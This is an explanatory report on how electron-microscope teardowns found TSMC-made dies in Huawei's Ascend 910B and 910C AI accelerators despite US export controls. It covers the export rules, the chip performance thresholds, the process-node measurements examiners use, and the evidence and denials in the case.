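# TSMC-made dies in Huawei's Ascend AI chips: how teardowns found them and what the case shows about verification

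## Huawei's Ascend chips and the rules that barred TSMC from making them

The Ascend 910B is an AI accelerator, a processor for training and running neural networks, from the Chinese company Huawei. The Canadian firm TechInsights takes electronic products apart and examines their parts. In October 2024, news broke that it had opened a 910B and found a processor made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). US export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. Later estimates were that two to three million of these processors had reached Huawei.

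Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* broke the news, which surprised people because they had credited the 910B to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs). An earlier article, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, had compared photographs of the 910B's silicon with its TSMC-made predecessor and described the newer chip as SMIC's. If that was right, China could already make a serious AI processor at home. US officials had doubted that SMIC could manufacture at this level in quantity, and the teardown gave those doubts some support. Even after Bloomberg's report, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible for Huawei to sneak so complex a design past TSMC through an intermediary,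 a company that orders in its own name for a barred buyer.

TSMC told Bloomberg that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said that it had produced no chips via TSMC since the US rule changes of that year, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". The latter claim is hard to reconcile with the research firm TrendForce's account that Baidu had ordered more than 1,000 of the chips the year before.

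### From design to card

An accelerator passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. The first stage is design. Engineers at Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon lay out the circuit with specialised software. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, only American firms have mature software for designing chips of this class.

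The foundry then builds the circuit, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The wafer is sawn into rectangles called dies, each carrying one circuit. A generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm). The figure is now more a label than a measurement of any one feature, but each foundry's version of a node has its own characteristic dimensions on the silicon.

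AI dies are large, which makes them expensive to manufacture. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that a 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of the 910B's 665.61 mm² dies. (Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives 106, but rectangular dies leave unusable space along the wafer's round edge.) Defects occur at random across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to have one. When Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies had no defects, compared with more than 90% for a much smaller Apple phone chip made with the same generation of technology.

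A bare die must be packaged before it can be used. Packaging joins it to other dies and seals them into a finished component, called the package. Either the foundry or a separate packaging and test company does this. In an AI accelerator, the package usually also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. The stacks sit right beside the processor die because neural networks need a lot of data moved very quickly. Packaging also ruins some good dies. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of Huawei's newer 910C packages survived the process.

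The package goes onto a circuit board with power supply and connectors to form a card or module, and the modules go into servers. Huawei sells Ascend processors in this form under the name Atlas. The Atlas 800 server, for example, holds eight Ascend 910 modules. A single card can therefore contain silicon from several manufacturers, and buyers can learn little from its brand about which ones.

### The Ascend 910, 910B and 910C

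Huawei's first data-centre accelerator, the Ascend 910, was openly made by TSMC. TechInsights describes a 456 mm² compute die, made on TSMC's 7 nm N7+ process, next to a 168 mm² die called Nimbus that handles communication with the rest of the system. Four channels of HBM provide 32 GB of memory. The compute die has 32 processing cores and a peak speed of 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, within 20% of Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator of the time. The chip was in production in 2019, and cards and servers began shipping in early 2020, before the sanctions cut off the supply.

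The 910B appeared in server products as early as 2022, according to work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited by Bloomberg. Its die is almost 50% larger than the 910's compute die and has fewer cores. Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the ban and was still using them years later. A laptop it released in late 2023, for example, ran on a 5 nm TSMC processor from that stockpile. Because the two dies differ, leftover 910 dies could not explain what TechInsights found in the 910B. Leftover 910B dies were harder to rule out at first, since nobody outside the companies knew whether Huawei had designed or ordered the chip before the ban.

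The 910C puts two 910B dies and HBM into one package, so a stock of two million dies is enough for at most one million 910Cs, and fewer after packaging losses. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model, and that Ascend chips were unattractive for training new models.

### The bars on supplying Huawei, 2019 and 2020

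The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, on 16 May 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (BIS, 2019) cites as grounds an indictment accusing Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran and obstructing the authorities. Suppliers now needed a licence to send them any goods under US jurisdiction, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

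TSMC could still make Huawei's chips. US export controls applied to a foreign-made product only if it contained enough controlled American content or met a narrow test for products of American technology, and chips made in Taiwan mostly fell outside both categories. Huawei used this gap to replace American chips with its own, which HiSilicon designed with American software and foreign foundries made on American machines.

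BIS moved to close this gap on 15 May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule. Under the text in the Federal Register (2020), the rule covers a foundry's chip if essential equipment in the plant derives from specified US technology and the chip comes from a design or technology that a designated Huawei company produced or developed. Such a chip needs a US licence, wherever the plant is, when there is knowledge that it is destined for a designated Huawei company. In practice, almost every foundry met the equipment condition, since CSIS found no 7 nm plant in the world that operated without controlled US technology.

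Chips already in production on 15 May could still ship until midnight on 14 September. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that the company had taken no new Huawei orders since the rule came in and had no plans to ship after the deadline, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* dates the end of shipments to 15 September.

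The May rule still let Huawei buy chips that other companies had designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended that in August. It extended the control to any transaction in which a designated Huawei company was purchaser, consignee or end-user, and to chips destined for parts or equipment that such a company made or bought. The rule therefore formally covered orders placed for Huawei in another company's name. But like the May version, it depended on the manufacturer knowing about Huawei's involvement, which intermediaries are used to hide.

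### The performance limits of 2022 and 2023

The Huawei rules depended on who the buyer was. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls that depended on the chip, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). These covered all of China, so even a Chinese designer with no connection to Huawei now needed a licence to have TSMC make a sufficiently powerful AI processor.

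The first version of the rules controlled a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its A100 by blowing tiny electrical fuses on the finished chip, kept its processing power the same, and legally sold it to China as the A800. US officials understood the loophole by December 2022, former officials told CSIS, but didn't close it until October 2023. According to CSET, the new rule dropped interconnect speed and based controls on total performance, performance density and whether the seller designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

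The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because industry datasheets count each of these as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip contains several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A chip with a datasheet speed of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800.

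The second measure is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimetres and includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, the raised three-dimensional kind that advanced nodes use. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that BIS added the density limit because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each below the TPP threshold, to match one restricted chip.

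A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it falls in any row of this table. The first two rows are the stricter tier. For chips in the other two, BIS created an exception that allows some exports after notice to the government.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
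| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The original Ascend 910, from 2019, falls in the stricter tier because of its density. It performs 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,096, below the 4,800 threshold. But its two dies total 624 mm², so its density is about 6.6. For a single die as large as the 910B's, with no other advanced logic in the package, the stricter tier begins at a TPP of about 3,940 and the lower tier at about 2,130, roughly half the original 910's TPP. After the new limits took effect on 17 November 2023, a Chinese company that wanted TSMC to make a data-centre processor of that size would have had to accept very poor performance or understate the chip's performance.

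### Why TSMC is a chokepoint

Chip manufacturing at 7 nm and below is a chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek all design chips and have TSMC make them, and shortages of TSMC capacity have limited even Nvidia's sales. Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries, but like TSMC they depend on US technology, so the same rules can reach them.

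A Chinese designer's realistic alternative to TSMC is SMIC, which has made 7 nm chips since 2021 or 2022 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and none has ever gone to China. Sources told CSIS in early 2025 that only about 20% of SMIC's 910B dies were fully functional, or 16 per wafer. Access to TSMC was therefore very valuable to Huawei, even though it had a domestic supplier.

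However, the control depends on how well the foundry knows its customers. The Taipei Times (2025) notes that chips TSMC makes for one company very often end up in another company's products, usually for legitimate reasons, as when Qualcomm and MediaTek processors go into Xiaomi phones. An order placed for a hidden buyer can therefore look much like an ordinary one.

### Timeline

- **16 May 2019:** BIS puts Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List.
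- **15 May 2020:** BIS extends the controls to foreign-made chips of Huawei's design; TSMC stops taking Huawei's orders.
- **15 September 2020:** TSMC ends shipments to Huawei.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS limits the performance of AI chips for China; revised limits take effect on 17 November 2023.
- **9 October 2024:** TechInsights releases its 910B analysis, by the date in TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*.
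- **22 October 2024:** Bloomberg reports the finding. Reuters reports that TSMC has alerted US authorities, as relayed by Bicheno (2024), in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*.
- **Late October 2024:** Reuters names the Chinese designer Sophgo as the intermediary; Sophgo denies any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024). TSMC halts shipments to the client at about this time.
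- **16 January 2025:** BIS publishes the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which presumes advanced chips to be controlled unless set conditions are met.
- **25 August 2025:** TechInsights (2025) announces its first analyses of the 910C, in which Notebookcheck reports TSMC dies again.

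## How a teardown identifies who made a chip

An examiner can usually work out which foundry made a chip without any documents from the companies involved. Even at the same nominal node, the spacing of the smallest structures on the silicon differs between foundries by a few nanometres. The examiner measures this spacing with an electron microscope and looks for a match among chips whose maker is known. The Washington Post's *Export controls failed to keep cutting-edge AI chips from China’s Huawei* (2024) compares this to authenticating a painting from its brushstrokes and pigments.

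### The laboratory work

The laboratory first has to get the product, which for a phone just means buying one. Hutcheson writes in *Huawei Strikes Back* that a Huawei Mate 60 Pro reached TechInsights' offices in Ottawa less than a week after it went on sale in China. Data-centre accelerators are harder to buy, and Gondola reports that in October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce banned Chinese citizens and companies from any dealings with TechInsights. The laboratory may also need more than one copy. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering in *SoK*, note that errors in preparing a sample can be irreversible and that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

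X-ray imaging comes early because it leaves the package intact. It shows how many dies the package contains, how big they are and how they are stacked. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe the first public teardown from the laboratory of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They used X-ray computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture, on a memory package from a Huawei phone. The die sizes they inferred were consistent with the known storage density of a process from the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

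X-rays are much less useful for the transistors themselves, because the features in modern chips are often too small for X-ray or optical methods (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025, *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*). Levi and Aeppli (2022) considered sharper X-ray imaging as a replacement for grinding chips. Puschner and colleagues thought such methods were promising but at an early stage, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*.

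Next, the examiner photographs the outside of the package, because opening it will destroy the markings. These often include a four-digit date code for the year and week, so 2035 means the 35th week of 2020. Most packages are plastic, and laboratories dissolve them with acid. Packages that hold several dies under a metal lid need milling instead. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes drilling off a processor's heat sink and then freeing the die with fuming nitric acid.

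The bare die has its own markings, which usually identify the design. The main chip in the Mate 60 Pro, for example, has "Hi36A0 GFCV120" on its die. Photographing the whole die does no further damage and shows its area and its floorplan, the arrangement of processor cores, memory blocks and other parts.

An examiner who compares two dies by area has to measure both in the same way. In *Chinese semiconductor industry*, a thread on the Sino Defence Forum, huemens and hvpc quote a paid TechInsights report that gives two areas for the Mate 60 Pro's die: 107.4 mm² measured from the die seal, a protective border around the circuit, and 110.8 mm² for the full piece of silicon. The two figures differ by about 3%, which is more than the 2% by which this die exceeded its predecessor.

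To see the circuit, the laboratory photographs each layer of the die, then removes it to expose the next. Removal destroys the layers, so only the images remain. A 7 nm chip has about a dozen layers of metal wiring above its transistors. The laboratory can etch them away with chemicals, polish them off or knock their atoms off with a beam of ions. It has to keep the surface flat and stop before damaging the layer underneath.

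At small nodes, starting from the back of the chip can be easier. DiBattista and colleagues thinned the silicon of a 10 nm chip to less than 5 micrometres and removed the rest with xenon difluoride gas. This gave them access to the wiring from below, but the gas also etched away the active parts of the transistors. A laboratory that wants to examine the shape of the transistors therefore needs another piece of the chip.

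Much of this is unnecessary if the only question is which foundry made the chip. The most useful step for that is a cross-section, a cut straight down through all the layers. It destroys the part of the chip that is cut, but Karadağ and colleagues write that examiners often sacrifice a whole sample to it at the start because it shows the material and thickness of every layer.

Ahmad and Wagner looked at their cross-sections with a transmission electron microscope, which passes electrons through a very thin slice. They cut in two perpendicular directions because each shows only some of the structures. Their most magnified images covered 321 nanometres across, enough for five or six transistor gates.

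A cut shows such a small part of the chip that it is easy to misread. One of their cuts showed a pattern of transistors that looked like an unusual type of processor logic. They then used energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies chemical elements, and found that they had cut into a block of memory next to the logic.

### Why each process has its own dimensions

The transistors in 7 nm chips are FinFETs. Current flows through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins, and a strip of material across the fins, called the gate, switches the current on and off. The wiring layers above the transistors are numbered upwards from metal 0. The distance from one fin, gate or wire to the next is called its pitch. Designers build most of the circuit from standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that share a fixed height so that they fit together in rows.

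A chip's designer has little control over these dimensions. The foundry builds its process around a small set of them, and customers have to follow its design rules. Even moving a design between two of TSMC's 7 nm processes, N7 and N7+, requires a new physical layout, according to WikiChip.

Foundries choose different dimensions because they make different compromises. TSMC kept the lower wiring of N7 at a pitch of 40 nm so it could still use double patterning, which prints lines twice as densely as a single exposure allows. SMIC had no EUV machines and had to increase density in other ways. Its N+2 process, the second generation of its 7 nm technology, fits three metal 1 wires into the space of two gates. This gives more room for connections inside each cell but complicates layout and manufacturing.

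The table compares N+2 with three TSMC processes: the original N7, N7+, which TSMC used for the first Ascend 910, and N6, a later refinement of N7. The figures for N7's pitches, cell heights and memory cell come from WikiChip, and most of the N6 figures come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of a MediaTek phone chip. Most of the N7+ column and the fin pitch for N+2 come from the forum user hvpc, who took the N+2 figures from TechInsights' report. A forum post is a weak source, but its gate pitch, metal 2 pitch and cell height for N+2 agree with the values implied by Ahmad and Wagner's comparisons.

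| | TSMC N7 | TSMC N7+ | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30 nm | 30 nm | 34 nm (measured) | 33 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm, or 64 nm in fast cells | 57 nm | 57 nm | 63 nm |
| Metal 2 pitch | 40 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm | 42 nm |
| Standard cell height | 240 nm, or 300 nm in fast cells | 240 nm | 240 nm | 252 nm |
| Metal 1 wires to gates | – | 3:2 | 1:1 | 3:2 |
| Isolation between cells | double | single | single | single |
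| Dense memory cell | 0.027 µm² | – | – | about 0.032 µm² |

(The memory figure for N+2 is a calculation. Ahmad and Wagner estimate 0.026 µm² for SMIC's next process, N+3, and say that memory shrank by about 19% between the two.)

An examiner deciding whether a die was made on TSMC's N7 process or SMIC's N+2 can start with gate pitch. It is 57 nm in TSMC's dense cells and 63 nm in SMIC's, a gap too large to be explained by a measurement error of a few percent. A reading near 57 nm therefore rules out N+2, but a reading near 63 nm doesn't rule out TSMC, because its fast cells have a gate pitch of 64 nm. In that case, the examiner also has to check the cell height, which is 300 nm for TSMC's fast cells and 252 nm for SMIC's cells.

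Fin pitch and metal 2 pitch are much less reliable. Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nm on N6. N6 is supposed to keep N7's pitches, but WikiChip lists N7's fin pitch as 30 nm, while Ahmad and Wagner say the usual figure is 33 nm. They also measured metal 2 pitch at about 43 nm instead of 40 nm, probably because the wires were sparse where they cut. A genuine TSMC chip would have looked more like one of SMIC's if judged by these two dimensions alone.

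The other rows help narrow down the process. One metal 1 wire per gate counts against N+2, but the 3:2 ratio fits both N+2 and N7+. Isolation between cells takes two gate pitches on N7 and one on the other three processes.

Memory cells also help identify the foundry, because a die repeats them in large regular blocks and the foundry optimises them for density. By the figures above, SMIC's cell takes up nearly a fifth more area than TSMC's. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* attributes the small size of TSMC's cell to its tight fin pitch.

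Materials and shapes also help identify who made a chip. At N7, TSMC replaced the tungsten in some of its transistor contacts with cobalt. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fins on SMIC's N+3 were about 9.5 times as tall as they were wide, compared with 7.8 times on TSMC's N6. They warn that they measured these fins from a handful of cuts, so the difference matters more than the exact numbers.

The upper wiring layers are weaker evidence of who made a chip, because their number and spacing depend on the design. Two phone chips made with the same process can have very different upper layers. For the same reason, two dies whose wiring layers match from top to bottom may well share a design.

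The absence of EUV doesn't identify SMIC either. James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm chips without it. In any case, Ahmad and Wagner could tell from their cross-sections whether a layer had needed double or quadruple patterning, but not what kind of light had printed it.

An examiner could mistake an SMIC chip for a TSMC one if SMIC copied TSMC's process closely enough. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reports many similarities between SMIC's first 7 nm process and TSMC's. heise online's *Surprise* lists an unexpectedly exact copy as one possible explanation for the TSMC finding in the Ascend 910B. SMIC's N+2 process isn't an exact copy, because its gate pitch and cell height differ from TSMC's.

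Gate pitch, the most useful measurement for identifying N+2, can't distinguish N+3 from N6 because it is 57 nm in both. An examiner would have to use other differences, such as the cell height (228 nm in N+3, 240 nm in N6) and the pitch of the metal 0 wires (32.5 nm in N+3, about 40 nm in N6).

### Reference libraries

An examiner needs something to compare these measurements with. The main dimensions of TSMC's processes are public, but detailed figures for SMIC's come largely from earlier teardowns. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, declined to print all of SMIC's pitches and told readers to buy TechInsights' report. Reports from TechInsights, in business since 1989, record a die's process, wiring stack, memory cells and main dimensions. Its *Enflame S60 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) attributes a Chinese AI chip to a specific variant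 of TSMC's N6 process.

A library also helps identify processes that nobody has seen before. By September 2022, TechInsights had found SMIC's first 7 nm process in a Bitcoin-mining chip. When the Mate 60 Pro came out a year later, the firm could compare the phone's chip with the mining chip. It found features typical of SMIC but a shorter standard cell, and concluded that the phone's chip was made with a newer version of the process, which it labelled N+2.

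Assigning a chip to a process node takes more judgement than identifying its foundry. Jones notes that SMIC's first 7 nm process had a larger fin pitch than TSMC's 10 nm process and the same gate and metal 2 pitches. People therefore disagreed about whether the process was really 7 nm, though they agreed that SMIC had made the chip.

However, the best library is private. Ahmad and Wagner, whose firm now competes with TechInsights, write that TechInsights had almost no credible competition for decades. Outsiders therefore had few other places to check its findings.

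Matching the process identifies the foundry, but a foundry makes chips for many customers on the same process. To identify the design, the examiner compares the die markings and floorplan with those of known chips. It is harder to establish when the die was made, because a foundry can run the same process for years without changing its main dimensions. The usual evidence is the date code on the package, but this gives the week of packaging, and the die may be much older.

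Whether the chip broke export rules is a separate question. After examining the Enflame S60, TechInsights listed it on its website with an export classification that would have made it a controlled AI chip. The firm changed the classification to "TBD" and then removed it after a reporter asked, according to NBC News Clone's *AI chip made for Chinese company draws scrutiny*, a rewritten version of an NBC report. TSMC didn't deny making the chip but said the classification was wrong.

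### Time, cost and errors

A teardown can give a first answer quickly. After examining the Mate 60 Pro for 24 hours, TechInsights announced that SMIC had made the phone's chip. Reconstructing a complete circuit takes far longer. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* estimates that imaging and processing the whole layout of one processor takes several months. The researchers needed only one block of memory, so they could ignore the rest of the chip, as can an examiner who needs to measure only a few pitches.

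Karadağ and colleagues say that sample preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, and that its practical use is therefore concentrated in national security and supply-chain work. SemiAnalysis had been building its laboratory for about a year and a half when it published its first public teardown.

Peer-reviewed research contains little about error rates at 7 nm. Most of the papers in Karadağ and colleagues' survey that name a node deal with chips between 180 and 28 nm, and only four cover FinFETs. The survey is also about recovering a chip's circuits, which is a different task from identifying its foundry. Much of the work it covers is hard to check. Thirty of the 187 papers had released tools, images or other material, and Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven.

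*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner and colleagues, gives error figures. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering, one team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, and the other tried to find them by comparing the design files with electron-microscope images of the finished chips. The second team found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nm, Electronics For You reports. It raised about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one per 3,000 cells. The comparison became difficult at 28 nm because a small impurity could block a whole row of cells.

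This task was harder than identifying a foundry in one respect. A team looking for a single altered cell has to check every cell, whereas gate pitch repeats across the die, so an examiner can skip a damaged area and measure elsewhere. But an examiner can also make errors that this study didn't test, such as comparing the chip with the wrong reference or failing to recognize a process that is missing from the library. Neither the study nor the survey measures how often such errors lead to the wrong foundry.

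Research on counterfeits has produced ways to identify a chip's origin without destroying it. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) identifies the origin of a memory chip from small variations in its response times, which reflect its architecture, layout and manufacturing process. The paper cites earlier work on identifying a chip's foundry and confirming which plant it came from. A method like this needs a working chip and a set of similar chips of known origin, so it suits a buyer who checks regular deliveries better than a laboratory with one unfamiliar processor.

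### Two Huawei chips

The Kirin 9000S, the chip in the Mate 60 Pro, surprised people in September 2023 because the 2020 rules had cut Huawei off from the TSMC 5 nm process used for its earlier Kirin 9000. TechInsights concluded from identifying features on the new die that SMIC had made it. Its first results showed a process more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm but with larger dimensions than 5 nm. Further measurements of the gate, fin and lower metal pitches pointed to 7 nm.

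PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin* reports a rival explanation from a user of X, who thought the Kirin 9000s was an old Kirin 9000 under a new name. A teardown photograph showed the date code 2035 on the package, which would date it to August 2020, before the ban took full effect. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes that the die markings were also similar to those on the older chips.

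The chip's measurements ruled out TSMC's 5 nm process. According to hvpc, that process has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 180 nm, compared with 63 nm and 252 nm in the Kirin 9000S. The floorplan also differed and included processor cores of Huawei's own design, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*. If the code were a date, it would place the chip before SMIC's first known 7 nm production, so it was almost certainly misleading.

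A few months later, Huawei released the Qingyun L540 laptop with a 5 nm processor, the Kirin 9006C. This time people speculated that SMIC had reached 5 nm. TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and found that TSMC had made the chip, as Bloomberg's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) reported on 5 January. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* explains that the die had the same process node and wiring stack as the Kirin 9000 in the firm's records, and a similar package.

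The method gave a clear answer both times, identifying one chip as new domestic production and the other as old stock from Taiwan. Both tests were fairly easy because the choice was between TSMC's 5 nm process and a process from SMIC, which for the phone chip meant a 13 nm difference in gate pitch. The Ascend 910B was harder because the examiner had to tell two 7 nm processes apart, and TSMC's dense cells differ from SMIC's by only 6 nm.

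The laptop also shows that evidence about dates can be much weaker. TechInsights found that the Kirin 9006C had been packaged in week 35 of 2020, the same week given by the misleading code on the SMIC-made phone chip. Here the date is believable because the die matched a design that TSMC had made for Huawei, and because TSMC could still legally ship to Huawei until mid-September that year. But this reasoning assumes that TSMC stopped supplying Huawei when the rules required it to. If TSMC had made more of the same dies in 2022, they could have looked identical under the microscope.

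## What the Ascend teardowns found

TechInsights examined the Ascend 910B in 2024 and the 910C in 2025, and found processor dies from TSMC in both. The 910C finding is better documented because the firm announced it in its own name, whereas anonymous sources told reporters about the 910B finding. The firm did not make its full analysis of either chip public.

### Why analysts credited the 910B to SMIC

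The belief that SMIC made the 910B was reasonable at the time. The chip appeared in technical documents in October 2022, two years after TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei, and the Mate 60 Pro teardown later proved that SMIC could make 7 nm chips for the company. CSET studied Huawei's documents for both generations of the chip and for more than 20 server products, and concluded that the 910B came from SMIC.

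CSET also took the chip's specifications as signs of trouble at SMIC. Models of the 910B have only 20 to 25 active processing cores, compared with 30 to 32 in models of the original 910. CSET suggested that either the die still had 32 cores and defects forced Huawei to switch some off, or Huawei had designed a smaller die to get more chips out of SMIC's limited capacity.

Photographs of the die, posted by a user called Kurnalsalts, fit neither explanation. Tom's Hardware reported the dimensions. The cache, vector unit and speed figures in this table come from CSET.

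| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Area | 456.25 mm² | 665.61 mm² |
| Cores on the die | 32 | 25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Shared on-chip memory (L2 cache) | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| Peak 16-bit speed, fastest model | 320 trillion operations per second | 400 trillion operations per second |

The new die was much larger and had 25 cores rather than 32. Tom's Hardware thought the extra area was most likely due to SMIC packing transistors less densely than TSMC. But added cache may also explain it. Based on CSET's figures, the extra 160 MB needs about 1.34 billion memory cells, which would take up about 36 mm² even with the small cells of TSMC's N7 process, before any wiring or control circuits. The second vector unit also makes each core bigger. Either foundry could therefore have made a die of this size.

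A photograph of a whole die can't show which foundry made it, because it doesn't resolve the gate pitch. The SMIC label was an assumption, and sources disagreed about which SMIC process was used. Tom's Hardware named N+1, and CSET named N+2.

### The 2024 examination of the 910B

According to heise online, TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor. This card is easy to confuse with the older Atlas 300T, which contains the original Ascend 910 that TSMC made legally. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the chip from the older card. Huawei's model names add to the confusion because, according to CSET, one version of the original chip is called the "910 B", with a space.

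In its August 2025 notice about the 910C, TechInsights confirmed that it had completed an analysis of the 910B's package and die in 2024. The notice doesn't name the foundry.

People who knew about the teardown told Bloomberg that TSMC had made the die. They asked for anonymity because the teardown report wasn't public, and said that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" accelerator. TechInsights declined to comment.

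Reuters had its own unnamed sources, whose account appeared in The Japan Times (2024). One said that the product was a 910B. Another wouldn't identify it but said that the TSMC chip was one of several in a larger component. That source also said that TechInsights had told TSMC about the chip before publishing, and that TSMC had then alerted the US Commerce Department a couple of weeks before the story broke. Tom's Hardware also cited Reuters but said that TSMC alerted the government only after TechInsights published. The release of TechInsights' report is dated 9 October, and "a couple of weeks" is too vague to show which version is right.

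The first named official to add details was from Taiwan's economic ministry, which told the news agency AFP that TSMC had informed it of the incident and had shipped nothing to the client involved since 11 October, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC had therefore cut off the client within days of the report's release, though the public learned of this only later that month.

### What TSMC and Huawei denied

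TSMC denied supplying Huawei after the 2020 deadline, but it didn't deny having made the die. Huawei's denial covered only chips it had produced "via TSMC", so it didn't rule out having obtained TSMC's dies from someone else. Read narrowly, both statements could be true if another company had placed the order.

Huawei's claim that it never launched the 910B is weaker. CSET found four 910B models in technical documents and reported that Huawei was offering the chip through its own cloud service. Bloomberg noted that Huawei had held no official launch event, so the claim may be true in that sense.

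### Could TSMC have failed to recognise the design?

The finding had several possible explanations. Huawei might have been using up chips from before the ban, TSMC might have been supplying Huawei through another company, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process very closely. Tom's Hardware added a fourth, that the US government had quietly licensed the sales.

Tom's Hardware doubted that an intermediary could get such a complex design past TSMC. heise online also argued that nobody could order a chip from TSMC without the foundry realising what it was making, though it allowed that Huawei might have changed the design so much that TSMC couldn't connect it with the original 910.

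Huawei had changed the design a lot, enlarging the die and increasing the cache sixfold. But CSET thought the cores looked very similar in both generations, so a close comparison might still have revealed the connection. The objection also depends on somebody at TSMC making that comparison for an order placed in another company's name.

Later evidence went against the objection. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* relays a Reuters report that the Chinese designer Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. This report also relied on anonymous sources, but the other explanations became very hard to defend in October 2025, when TSMC said that production and sales of the chips in question had been halted since October 2024, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

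TSMC halted production in 2024, so a stockpile made before the 2020 ban can't account for all of these dies. The statement also rules out an SMIC copy, since TSMC was describing its own production. A secret licence seems unlikely, because TSMC reported the matter to the Commerce Department as a possible breach.

### Did SMIC make a version too?

SMIC probably made 910B dies as well, but the evidence comes from production estimates and industry sources. CSIS's sources, for example, gave a yield for SMIC's version of the die. An anonymous insider quoted by TrendForce called the chip with the TSMC die a "variant" of the 910B, which also suggests there was more than one version.

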